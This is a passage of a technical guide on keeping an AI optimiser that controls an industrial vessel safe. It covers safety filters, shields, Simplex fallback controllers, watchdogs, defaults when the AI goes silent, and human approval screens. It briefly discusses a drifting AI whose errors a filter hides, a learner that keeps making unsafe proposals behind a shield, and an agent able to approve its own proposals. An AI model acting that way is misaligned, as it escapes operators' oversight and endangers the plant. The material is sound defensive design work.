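A simple rule that shuts the inlet at 3.6 m would limit the overshoot in this example to 2.5 cm, because it does not depend on any assumed outflow. Engineers could also design the filter to assume zero outflow. It would then allow only 4 litres a second at 3.4 m, and the usual 20 only at 2.6 m or below.

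A wrong level reading can make the filter unsafe, whatever outflow it assumes. If the transmitter reads 0.4 m low, the filter permits 13 litres a second when the vessel is actually at its ceiling, and does not detect that the vessel is full until the point of overflow. The filter should therefore use a different sensor from the optimiser's, or the higher of two readings. Comparing flow with level, as described earlier and as *Secure PLC Coding Practices* also recommends, would reveal many such faults.

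### Predictive safety filters

The one-step rule assumes that the valve can reach any setting immediately. Suppose the inlet valve can change the flow by only 2 litres a second in each ten-second step. With the level at 3.4 m and the inflow at 15 litres a second, the rule requires a cut to 9, but the valve can only get down to 13 in the next step. A filter for this vessel therefore has to check more than one step ahead.

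*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter for an AI's commands. At each step, the filter searches for a backup plan, a series of commands whose first is as close as possible to the AI's, that keeps the system within every limit and ends in a condition already known to be safe. It sends only the first command of the plan, then searches again at the next step.

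For the slow valve, a safe end condition is a level no higher than 3.6 m with an inflow of 5 litres a second or less. Suppose the optimiser sends 17. The fastest way to close the valve afterwards is 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, then 5. With 5 litres a second leaving, this adds 420 litres and raises the level to 3.61 m, so 17 is not acceptable. A plan that starts at 16.6 keeps the level just below 3.6 m, so the filter sends roughly that. The slow valve makes the one-step rule impossible to follow, but it can still close in time to keep the level safe.

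When the search finds no plan, perhaps because the level is higher than the model predicted, the filter continues with the rest of its previous plan. If that plan runs out before the search succeeds again, a simple controller designed for the safe end condition takes over.

This method needs a model of how the plant responds over many steps, which engineers may learn from data. In the simplest version, Wabersich and Zeilinger keep the plant within the region where the model is accurate. Their full version allows for model errors by leaving wider margins in the plan, and guarantees that the plant stays within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability. That probability depends on the errors the designers assumed, so engineers cannot treat it as a measured probability of failure on demand. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum, which is very different from a chemical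 plant.

In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) write that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. If a disturbance pushed the vessel to 3.65 m, for example, no plan could satisfy a ceiling of 3.6 m from the first moment, so the search would find no solution. Their remedy is a second calculation that treats the limits as soft. It always has a solution, and it steers the plant back towards conditions in which the normal filter works. They tested it on numerical examples.

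### Shielding

Most of the calculation for a shield is done before the plant starts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a coarse model of the plant, which has a limited number of states, and a set of safety rules. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". A program then treats safety as a game in which the plant makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield blocks any command that would let the plant force a violation of the rules, and permits all others.

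Their example is a 100-litre water tank. Its inlet valve is either open, letting in 1 to 2 litres a second, or shut. Outflow ranges from 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out. It would still work with a blocked outlet, which defeated the vessel's filter, because its designers allowed for zero outflow.

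Alshiekh and colleagues state explicitly that the shield's proof covers only plants that behave as the model describes. A burst pipe, for example, might drain 3 litres a second when the model allows at most 1. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller, so nothing requires the shield to respond well to it.

The tank's game had 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. In operation, the shield only looks up its answer, which suits a PLC. Larger models are harder to shield. A model with ten variables and 100 possible readings for each has 10²⁰ combinations, so shielding is probably best suited to small functions such as a single valve or pump.

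| | Barrier function | Predictive filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must supply | A measure of distance from danger and a model of one step | A model of many steps, its likely errors and a safe end condition | Formal safety rules and a model with a limited number of states |
| Guarantee, if the model is right | The plant never leaves the safe region | The plant stays within its limits with a chosen probability | The plant never breaks the rules |
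| Calculation at each step | One line of arithmetic for the vessel, but often an optimisation | An optimisation over the whole plan | A lookup |

The barrier function requires the least computation for the vessel, partly because the vessel happens to be an easy case. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that in discrete time, finding the nearest permitted command is generally a nonconvex problem. A search can then return a command that isn't the nearest, or take longer than the control cycle allows. A plant that needs such a search might run it on a separate industrial computer and keep the simpler checks in the PLC.

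### Results from tests

In the tank simulation, Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning controllers with and without a shield. Both kinds found the most energy-efficient way to run the tank, and the shielded ones found it sooner, so the shield did not reduce performance. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

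A shield can also keep a learner from finding the best solution. In one test, a robot had to move around a grid while avoiding another robot. When the shield checked only the learner's first choice of move and picked any substitute itself, the learner settled on a route that was not the best. It found the best route when it could submit three moves in order of preference. An optimiser could similarly send its second and third choices of setpoint along with its first.

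The nuclear reactor study described earlier, *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, is closer to industrial control. Its safety layer reduced the learned controllers' safety-margin violations to about the size of the conventional controller's.

Fixed rules for the language-model agents in the acetone plant had mixed results, but this is weaker evidence about safety filters because the rules did not predict what the plant would do next.

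These results are encouraging, but filters tend to perform better in simulation than in a real plant. Alshiekh and colleagues built the shields for their grid tests from exact models of the grid. A plant owner has only an approximate model, and its errors are likely to be largest in the unusual conditions where the filter matters most. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that needing a model is their method's main drawback, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one nobody can tell which commands are unsafe in which conditions. That seems right, but the required model can be much simpler than the AI's own model. The vessel's filter needs only the cross-section and a minimum outflow, and an engineer can check both.

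### Limits that conflict

Two limits can each be reasonable but impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the inflow is 20 litres a second and the filter calls for a cut to 9. If the rate limit applied in both directions, it would allow a cut only to 17, and the level could keep rising for several more steps. The rate limit in the vessel's table therefore applies only to increases.

Two filters can also conflict. For example, the next stage of the plant might need a level of at least 3.0 m, protected by a second barrier function that assumes the largest outflow, 23 litres a second. At a level of 3.3 m, this second filter requires an inflow of at least 17 litres a second, while the overflow filter, which assumes the smallest outflow, permits at most 11. No setpoint satisfies both, even though the level is exactly halfway between its limits and the vessel is in no danger.

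The filters conflict because they make opposite assumptions. If both use the measured outflow, they agree on any inflow within 6 litres a second of it. Engineers should therefore design a plant's filters together and decide in advance which limit takes priority if a conflict remains. On this vessel, that would presumably be the overflow limit. A predictive filter can include both limits in one calculation, but it still needs a rule for when no plan satisfies both.

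### Filters that hide a failing AI

A working filter can keep a plant running normally while the AI behind it gets worse. If the optimiser drifts and sends setpoints that would overfill the vessel, the filter trims them, the level stays below the ceiling, and the operator's screen looks much as it did before. The optimiser's errors become visible only when conditions fall outside the filter's own model, and by then the plant has been relying on the filter alone to prevent an overfill.

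A shield replaces a learning controller's unsafe proposals with safe actions. Designers can credit the controller with the reward that the safe action earned. Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe proposals can then become part of the controller's best strategy, since it never has to learn to avoid them. The shield must therefore stay in place permanently. Penalising unsafe proposals discourages them but does not guarantee that they disappear.

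The PLC should therefore count the filter's interventions and raise an alarm when they become too frequent or too large. With ten-second steps, the optimiser sends 8,640 setpoints a day. If the filter usually changes 30 of them and one day changes 2,000, someone should investigate even if the level never went near 3.6 m. The size of each change also matters, because reducing a setpoint from 15 to 9 is much more concerning than reducing it from 9.1 to 9.0.

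The count is useful only if interventions are rare in normal operation. The cautious filter that assumed an outflow of 5 would trim the optimiser's setpoints for most of an ordinary day, and operators would soon learn to ignore its alarm. This is another reason to use the measured outflow where engineers can justify it.

CISA advises owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to identify the AI in the logs separately from people and other machines. For the vessel, each record should contain the setpoint the optimiser sent, the one the PLC used and the reason for any difference. The PLC should also send the optimiser the value it used. Otherwise, the optimiser may send a higher setpoint because 15 had less effect than expected.

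The same records matter when engineers retrain the model. If the plant's database pairs a setpoint of 15 with the rise in level from an inflow of 9, the new model will learn that the vessel fills more slowly than it does.

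## Switching from the AI to a fallback

A safety filter corrects setpoints one at a time, which is enough while most of the optimiser's setpoints are right. If most need correcting, or none arrive, a simpler, verified controller, called a fallback controller, has to take over running the vessel.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a takeover is Simplex, from the 1990s. Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. An advanced controller, which nobody has to prove safe, runs the plant most of the time. A baseline controller usually performs less well but is simple enough to verify. In every cycle, a verified decision module checks whether the advanced controller's command would keep the plant safe, and switches to the baseline controller if it would not. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system that keeps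 the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

Sha's paper also discusses whether it helps to build several different versions of a program. Foo summarises the argument in slides of the same title: splitting a development budget between versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on how they fit together, and a simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions matters more. By this reasoning, a second neural network would be a poor fallback for the vessel's optimiser, even if another supplier built it.

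A better one is the simple formula from the discussion of TR 5469, with its target lowered from 3.4 to 3.1 m:

setpoint = outflow + 0.5 × (3.1 − level)

Flows are in cubic metres a minute here. The formula will never find the most efficient flow, but that is the optimiser's job.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as an architecture for process control, and argues that such techniques become more important as controllers adopt machine learning. But Simplex protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the baseline controller and decision module must run in every cycle, and that an operating system fault can crash either one. On the vessel, both should therefore run in the PLC rather than on the optimiser's server, and the trip at 3.8 m should remain as a backup.

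### Why the switch has to come before the limit

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two terms needed for the decision module. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. It is recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from there, can keep the plant within the recoverable states. Some admissible states are not recoverable, because a plant takes time to respond.

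The vessel's slow inlet valve shows the difference. It can cut the flow by at most 2 litres a second in each ten-second step, and engineers assume that at least 5 litres a second always leaves. If the fallback takes over at an inflow of 15 litres a second, the calculation is:

inflow over the next five steps = 13, 11, 9, 7, 5 litres a second

excess over outflow = 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 litres a second

liquid added = (8 + 6 + 4 + 2) × 10 s = 200 litres

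rise in level = 0.2 m³ ÷ 2 m² = 0.10 m

The fallback has to take over by the time the level reaches 3.50 m to keep it below the 3.6 m ceiling. The table shows the same calculation for other inflows, rounded to the centimetre.

| Inflow at the switch (litres a second) | Further rise while the valve closes | Highest recoverable level | Peak if the switch waits until 3.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 m | 3.60 m | 3.60 m |
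| 15 | 0.10 m | 3.50 m | 3.70 m |
| 20 | 0.25 m | 3.35 m | 3.85 m |
| 23 | 0.36 m | 3.24 m | 3.96 m |

At an inflow of 20 litres a second, a fallback that waits until the level reaches the ceiling cannot keep it from reaching the trip, even if the fallback works perfectly. The highest level from which the fallback can recover also varies with the inflow, so no single alarm level can mark it.

The table shows that the vessel's target level of 3.4 m is outside the recoverable region at the usual throughput of 20 litres a second. If the outflow suddenly dropped to 5 litres a second, the fallback could not keep the level below the ceiling. The owner could lower the target, or fit a valve that closes twice as fast, which would move the edge of the region to about 3.5 m. The region is smaller if the outlet can close completely. From a throughput of 15 litres a second, the level would then rise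 by 0.25 m before the inflow stopped.

The decision module also has to allow for the time between checks, because the optimiser keeps control until the next one. A common remedy, described in the 2020 paper, is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the plant can change between checks. At an inflow of 15, the worst the optimiser can do in ten seconds is open the valve to 17. That raises the level by 6 cm, and it rises another 15 cm before the fallback can stop it, so the switch has to happen at 3.39 m.

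*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a less cautious rule. Its decision module predicts where the advanced controller's actual command will take the system in one step, and switches only if the predicted state is outside the safe region. Under this rule, an optimiser that was already closing the valve at full speed could keep control up to 3.50 m. The rule leaves less of the vessel unused but relies on the valve following the command.

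Designers can work out the switching conditions beforehand, as in the table, or check each command the AI proposes while the plant runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes runtime checks that verify a whole sequence of commands and use a stored safe sequence if verification takes too long. The vessel needs only a short table, which fits easily in a PLC.

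### The aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this approach. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out an architecture for run-time assurance, which means monitoring a function while it runs and overriding it when necessary. The standard presents this as an alternative to design-time assurance, where developers show beforehand that the function is safe. ASTM intends it for functions not built to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products.

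The monitor, switch and backup must still meet whatever level of design assurance the aircraft's safety assessment requires, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, a catalogue entry on F3269. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this focus on verifying the parts around an advanced controller as one school of thought on certifying controllers that cannot pass today's certification standards.

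Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including authors from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, discuss the reasoning for a revision of the standard. The title they give for the standard mentions only unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems in general.

F3269 does not apply to chemical plants, where IEC 61511 still governs how much risk reduction can be credited to the control system. It is useful to a plant owner mainly as a template for dividing up the verification work. An aircraft's backup also has to keep the aircraft flying. The vessel's fallback has an easier task because the vessel can usually be shut down if the fallback fails.

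### What should trigger the switch

A check on level and inflow detects only the hazard its designers modelled. Other triggers can show that the optimiser can no longer be trusted while the level is still normal. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Trigger | Test on the vessel | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missed heartbeat | The optimiser's message counter has not gone up for 20 seconds | The counter keeps rising although the calculation behind it has stalled |
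| Stale data | The newest reading behind the setpoint is more than 30 seconds old | A frozen transmitter sends an old value with a new time stamp |
| Inputs outside the training range | Outflow is below 1.0 m³ a minute, the lowest in the training data | Each input is normal but the combination is new |
| Repeated filter interventions | The filter has changed 10 of the last 30 setpoints | The filter's own model is wrong |
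| Disagreement with a second estimate | Over five minutes, the level has changed by 5 cm more or less than the flow meters imply | Both estimates are wrong in the same way |

A heartbeat is a regular signal that the sender is still running. Each heartbeat resets a timer, usually called a watchdog, in the PLC. If the timer runs out, the PLC switches to the fallback.

The vessel's dimensions set the longest safe timeout. Suppose the inflow is 15 litres a second and the level is 3.4 m when the optimiser stops sending messages and the outflow drops to 5 litres a second. The level can then rise 0.10 m before the vessel leaves the recoverable region. At a net inflow of 10 litres a second, that takes 20 seconds. With a message every ten seconds, the PLC can tolerate one missed message but not much more.

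Lost connections are a normal hazard for this kind of AI. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, in which 26% of operational AI deployments had write access to control systems, usually through the cloud. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether the AI had such access. An owner who doesn't know whether the AI can write to a controller has presumably not decided what that controller should do when the AI stops responding.

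Comparing two estimates of the plant's condition works better than comparing the optimiser's setpoint with the fallback's, because a good optimiser will often improve on a simple formula by choosing a different setpoint. Even then, a flow meter that is wrong by 1% at 20 litres a second shifts the calculated level by 6 mm a minute, or 5 cm in just over eight minutes. The test in the table therefore compares changes over five minutes and then starts again.

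### False switches and rapid switching

Each trigger will sometimes fire when nothing is wrong. The PLC checks the optimiser 8,640 times a day. If each of the five triggers gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the vessel switches to the fallback needlessly more than four times a day. Every switch reduces efficiency somewhat and disturbs the next stage, and operators who see this many false alarms may find a way to disable the triggers.

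Requiring three bad checks in a row removes most random false alarms, but it delays the switch to the fallback by 20 seconds. At a net inflow of 10 litres a second, the level rises 0.10 m in that time. This delay suits a trigger that gives early warning, such as an outflow just below the training range, but the check on the recoverable region should act at once.

Returning control to the optimiser can also cause problems. Suppose the PLC switches to the fallback at 3.39 m and switches back as soon as the level is below 3.39 m. The fallback lowers the level by a centimetre, the optimiser takes over and raises it again, and control passes back and forth every minute or so, which wears out the valve. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using different thresholds for the two directions. If the PLC returns control to the optimiser only below 3.2 m, the fallback formula needs at least four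 minutes to bring the level down from 3.39 m.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* adds a dwell time, a minimum period under the baseline controller, so that the system settles before the advanced controller returns. This is sensible, but a settled plant doesn't show that the AI has recovered. If a downstream filter is blocked, for example, the fallback will steady the level within minutes, and the optimiser will then send the same bad setpoint. The PLC should also check that the original trigger has cleared before it switches back. After a second or third switch for the same cause, it should keep the optimiser off until someone has investigated. An automatic return is reasonable after a short network dropout, though.

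### What the plant should do when the AI goes silent

The fallback formula needs readings of level and outflow, and the fault that cut off the optimiser may have cut off those readings too. Some plants may have no fallback controller. In either case, the PLC needs a fixed default. The table shows what four common defaults do to a vessel that starts at 3.1 m with 20 litres a second flowing in and out.

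| Default | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hold the last inflow, 20 litres a second | A blocked filter halves the outflow, and the level reaches the trip in 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Return to a fixed inflow of 12 | If the outflow stays at 20, the vessel is empty in about 13 minutes; if it falls to 10, the level reaches the trip in about 12 |
| Ramp down by 2 litres a second every ten seconds | With the outflow at 20, the vessel is empty in about 6 minutes |
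| Shut the inlet at once | With the outflow at 20, the vessel is empty in about 5 minutes |

Holding the last value causes no disturbance and is usually the best choice for a few seconds, but it becomes dangerous as soon as the rest of the plant changes. A fixed setpoint is safer only if the outflow happens to stay close to it. The two defaults that end with a closed inlet prevent overflow but can run the downstream pump dry, so a low-level switch must also stop the pump. Ramping down gives the next stage slightly more time to adjust and avoids a sudden change in the supply pipe.

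None of the four responds to the level in the vessel, so a fallback controller with its own sensor is better than any of them. The PLC could hold the last inflow for up to 20 seconds, then switch to the fallback formula, and shut the inlet and stop the pump only if the level reading is missing too.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes another option, in which the plant follows the most recent sequence of commands that the backup system has found to be safe. On the vessel, that might be a plan to close the valve in steps. This is better than an arbitrary constant, but it still depends on the outflow assumed when the plan was made.

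On other equipment, stopping can cause the accident. Suppose an AI sets the speed of a pump that cools a reactor. The reaction gives off 400 kilowatts, and the reactor holds 2,000 kg of liquid that needs 4 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by one degree:

400 ÷ (2,000 × 4) = 0.05 °C a second, or 3 °C a minute

If the pump shuts off when the AI stops responding, the reactor heats up by 30 °C in ten minutes, and in practice sooner, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. Holding the last pump speed is also unsafe if the reaction was just beginning to accelerate. The usual default would be full cooling, but that also needs checking, because in some processes too much cooling lets unreacted material build up and react all at once later. Engineers therefore have to choose a default separately for each of the AI's outputs.

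### Smooth transfer

When the fallback takes over, its first setpoint may be far from the optimiser's last. If the optimiser's last setpoint was 20 litres a second and the fallback formula gives 12, the setpoint drops by 8 litres a second in one cycle. With a fast valve, this sudden drop can send a pressure wave through the supply pipe and upset the equipment upstream.

Engineers avoid the jump by starting the fallback at the old value. The PLC adds 8 to the formula's result at transfer, then steadily reduces this offset to zero over, say, two minutes.

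Many conventional controllers add up past errors, so that a small but lasting error eventually produces a strong correction. This can cause trouble when such a controller is the fallback. Suppose it has a target of 3.1 m and sits idle while the optimiser holds the level at 3.4 m. It adds up the 0.3 m error all day, and by the time it takes over, the sum may be so large that it shuts the inlet completely. To prevent this, the PLC keeps resetting the idle controller's memory so that its output matches the setpoint in use. When the optimiser returns, it should likewise start from the fallback's current setpoint.

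A smooth transfer uses up some of the level margin that the fallback needs. Over the two minutes, it adds an average of 4 litres a second to the flow the formula specifies, so the vessel takes in about 480 litres extra, which raises the level by a further 0.24 m. Closing the slow valve at full speed would let in only about 160 litres extra. A smooth transfer therefore suits a lost heartbeat at 3.0 m, but at the edge of the recoverable region the fallback should close the valve as fast as possible.

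### Google's data-centre cooling

DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres is probably the best-documented industrial AI with a published fallback. It began in 2016 as an advisory system. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that managers who followed its recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort to implement, and asked whether the system could carry them out itself.

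Every five minutes, cloud software in DeepMind's 2018 system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sent its chosen actions to the site. DeepMind called this direct control, but the local control system carried out the actions, so it is closer to supervisory AI.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, most of which have a counterpart on the vessel.

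| Safeguard | Counterpart on the vessel |
|---|---|
| Estimating uncertainty and discarding low-confidence actions | None, because the PLC makes no use of the optimiser's confidence |
| Verifying actions in the cloud and again on site | Limits inside the optimiser, then the checks in the PLC |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | Heartbeat and watchdog |
| Continuous monitoring for broken safety constraints | Decision module |
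| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Default on loss of the AI |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | Fallback controller |
| Smooth transfer during failover | The addition that shrinks over two minutes |
| Human override at any time | A switch that turns the optimiser off |

As described, DeepMind's failover happens if the AI system violates the safety constraints, whereas a Simplex decision module switches before a violation. DeepMind's arrangement is sound if the constraints are set well short of dangerous conditions. They may have been, since Gamble and Gao say that the team confined the AI to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. Gamble and Gao don't say what the neutral state was, but presumably it kept the cooling running.

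At launch, the autonomous system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline, and after nine months it used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The developers produced these figures themselves and compared the system with past performance, not with similar data centres running without the AI over the same period. The figures also don't measure safety. Gamble and Gao report that the system was operating "safely and dependably", but they don't say how often it failed over or how often an operator switched it off, which an owner planning a similar system would most want to know.

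Later accounts add little evidence of how reliable the fallback proved to be. Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls Google's work the industry's most visible use of machine learning in data-centre operations and describes it as running across the company's global fleet. This is good evidence that the approach became well known, but the article still cites the 40% saving from the advisory system.

### Whether people can take over by hand

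Many plans name the operator as the last fallback. This is often realistic if only the optimiser is lost, because the ordinary controllers and screens still work and the operator just has to enter a setpoint. Taking over is much harder if the same fault or attack also disables the central control system.

The best recent figures on that harder case come from a survey that SANS (2026) presented in November. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports the answers of 696 practitioners who were asked whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they fully could, while 34% said they partially could and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% or so presumably could not.

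The 15% figure soon entered the policy debate, appearing in the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report of 17 November 2026 with recommendations for the US Congress and administration (The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026). The survey question concerned the loss of central control, and respondents judged their own plants, so the figure doesn't mean that only 15% of plants could cope without their AI. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) shows that a security company sponsored the survey, though nothing suggests that this affected the answers.

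The 40% who did not know may be the more important result, because it suggests that many plants have never tried. Security chiefs in the same survey were far more confident. All of them expected their plants to keep running through a complete failure of the office IT systems, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls. That scenario is milder, though, and SANS cautions that this group was smaller. The people who would do the work are also often missing from the preparations, as only 58% of the leaders said their tabletop exercises required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators to attend. And 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk.

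In a 2023 SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. Comparing this with the 2026 result can't establish a decline, because the questions differ too much. A plan for reduced running may cover a few hours, while the 2026 question was about two days.

Two days is a demanding test, as the vessel example shows. If an operator sets the inlet valve by hand and the inflow is within 1 litre a second of the outflow, the level can rise from 3.1 m to the 3.6 m ceiling in just under 17 minutes. Someone therefore has to check it about every 15 minutes, or 192 times in 48 hours. A plant with 20 such vessels needs 80 checks an hour, day and night, and more when the flows change.

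SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode (Infosecurity Magazine, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026). For a plant with an AI optimiser, it makes sense to rehearse losing the optimiser alone separately from losing both the optimiser and the control system. The automatic fallback also needs testing, because a controller that sits idle for a year can develop hidden faults, just as a trip can. Running the vessel on the fallback for one shift a month would reveal many of those faults and give the operators some practice without the AI.

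## Human approval of AI actions

The fallback controller and the trip act without human approval. Many owners also want a person to approve the optimiser's changes before they reach the plant. The protection this adds depends mainly on how much time the person has and what they can check.

### Three forms of approval

An operator can approve each action before the AI takes it, watch the AI and veto anything that looks wrong, or approve in advance a range within which the AI may act alone.

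| Form | If the operator does nothing | Where it fits | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Nothing changes | Decisions that can wait several minutes | Raising throughput for a new production plan |
| Supervision with a veto | The change goes ahead | Small changes with slow, reversible effects | Moving the inflow from 15 to 16 litres a second after a minute's notice |
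| Approval of a range in advance | The AI keeps acting within the range until the approval expires | Frequent corrections | Any inflow from 12 to 18 litres a second this shift, while the level is below 3.3 m |

The vessel's optimiser sends a setpoint every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. An operator who took two minutes to check each one could check only 30 an hour, even with no other duties. Operators could keep up with the optimiser, or with a faster system that sends a command every second, only by approving commands without checking them.

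A veto works only if the operator has time to notice a problem, understand it and act. When the inflow exceeds the outflow by 1 litre a second, the level takes almost 17 minutes to climb from 3.1 m to the ceiling, as in manual running. If the inflow is 20 litres a second and the outflow drops to 5, the operator has 67 seconds. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Under a veto, the AI's action also goes ahead unless the operator objects, so a veto offers no protection while the operator is away from the screen.

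Approving a range lets the operator make one careful decision per shift, which the PLC then enforces. Engineers can check the range beforehand. In the example, if the outflow suddenly fell to 5 litres a second, the fallback controller would take over at 3.3 m and stop the level rising at about 3.55 m, even with the slow valve described earlier. However, an operator may renew the same range every morning out of habit, so the approval should lapse when its assumptions change, for instance when someone starts work on the outlet pipe.

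### What the approval screen should show

Suppose the optimiser needs human approval to raise the level from 3.1 to 3.3 m before a busy period. A useful request might look like this.

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Inflow from 15 to 16 litres a second for 400 seconds, then back to 15 |
| Present values | Inflow 15, outflow 15, level 3.10 m |
| Reason | The next stage will draw more from 14:00 |
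| Predicted effect | Level reaches 3.30 m in about seven minutes |
| Worst case | If the outflow fell to 5 now, the level would reach the ceiling in 91 seconds unless something cut the inflow |
| Independent evidence | A pressure gauge that the optimiser doesn't use puts the level at 3.08 m |
| Way to undo it | An inflow of 15 stops the rise; 14 lowers the level again |
| Expiry | The request lapses two minutes after it appears |

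The predicted effect should come from a conventional calculation based on the flows and the vessel's cross-section. If the optimiser made the prediction, an error in its model would make both the proposal and the prediction look reasonable.

Independent evidence also matters, because an operator who sees only the optimiser's transmitter reading cannot tell when it is 0.4 m low. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For the vessel, someone could check the level at a sight glass.

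Undoing a command doesn't always undo its effect. Returning the inflow to 15 leaves the extra liquid in the vessel, and if the optimiser had added a chemical, nobody could take it out again. The operator needs to know this before approving a command.

If nobody answers an approval request, nothing should change. When the operator approves a request, the PLC should repeat its checks, because the outflow may have dropped while the operator was reading. But the safety filter and the fallback controller must be able to make protective cuts without approval. Otherwise, if the outlet blocks and the optimiser's request to cut the inflow goes unanswered, the vessel will keep filling.

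The approver should be the operator in charge of the vessel, working under their own login. The optimiser's account must not be able to approve anything, or an agent could accept its own proposals. A second person should review changes that are irreversible or that take the vessel outside the conditions it has run in before. This review is more useful if the second person decides before seeing the operator's decision. New model versions and changes to alarm settings should go through change control, not the approval screen.

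Refusing an AI's proposed action should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. A screen with a one-click "approve" button and a compulsory form for refusals would similarly discourage operators from refusing wrong actions.

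### Whether people catch the AI's errors

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine. If the machine considers more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Her examples came from process plants and similar settings, and *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) notes that she introduced the argument with power grids.

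Bainbridge was also concerned that operators, who learn how a vessel behaves by controlling it, lose that knowledge when a machine takes over. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors may never have done so. Someone who has never filled the vessel manually may not notice that the predicted level rises too slowly for the proposed inflow.

This loss of skill makes it harder for operators to catch errors during normal running and to take over by hand after a failure. CISA lists skill loss among the risks of relying on AI. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* predicts that operators of new reactors will perform few manual actions in routine operation and depend entirely on displays for signs of trouble. One remedy for the vessel would be to occasionally hide the optimiser's proposal until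 the operator has entered their own setpoint. This would keep operators in practice and show how often they disagree with the AI.

Newer experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Most were done in medicine or online. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

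Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the errors. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The AI's suggestions were also wrong far more often than a plant would tolerate. A lower error rate might not improve detection, though, because people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

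A study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses found a similar problem. Participants used three AI tools on ten historical patient cases, according to *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) from TDAI, Ohio State University's data institute. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate predictions degraded it by more than 100%. The loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases, and misled participants got them the wrong way round. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* adds that nurses handled the cases behind this loss easily without AI.

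In the nursing study, performance collapsed even when the tool displayed data that didn't support its own prediction. So an independent level reading beside the optimiser's proposal is necessary, but the operator may still overlook it. Showing the readings first and the proposal a few seconds later might help.

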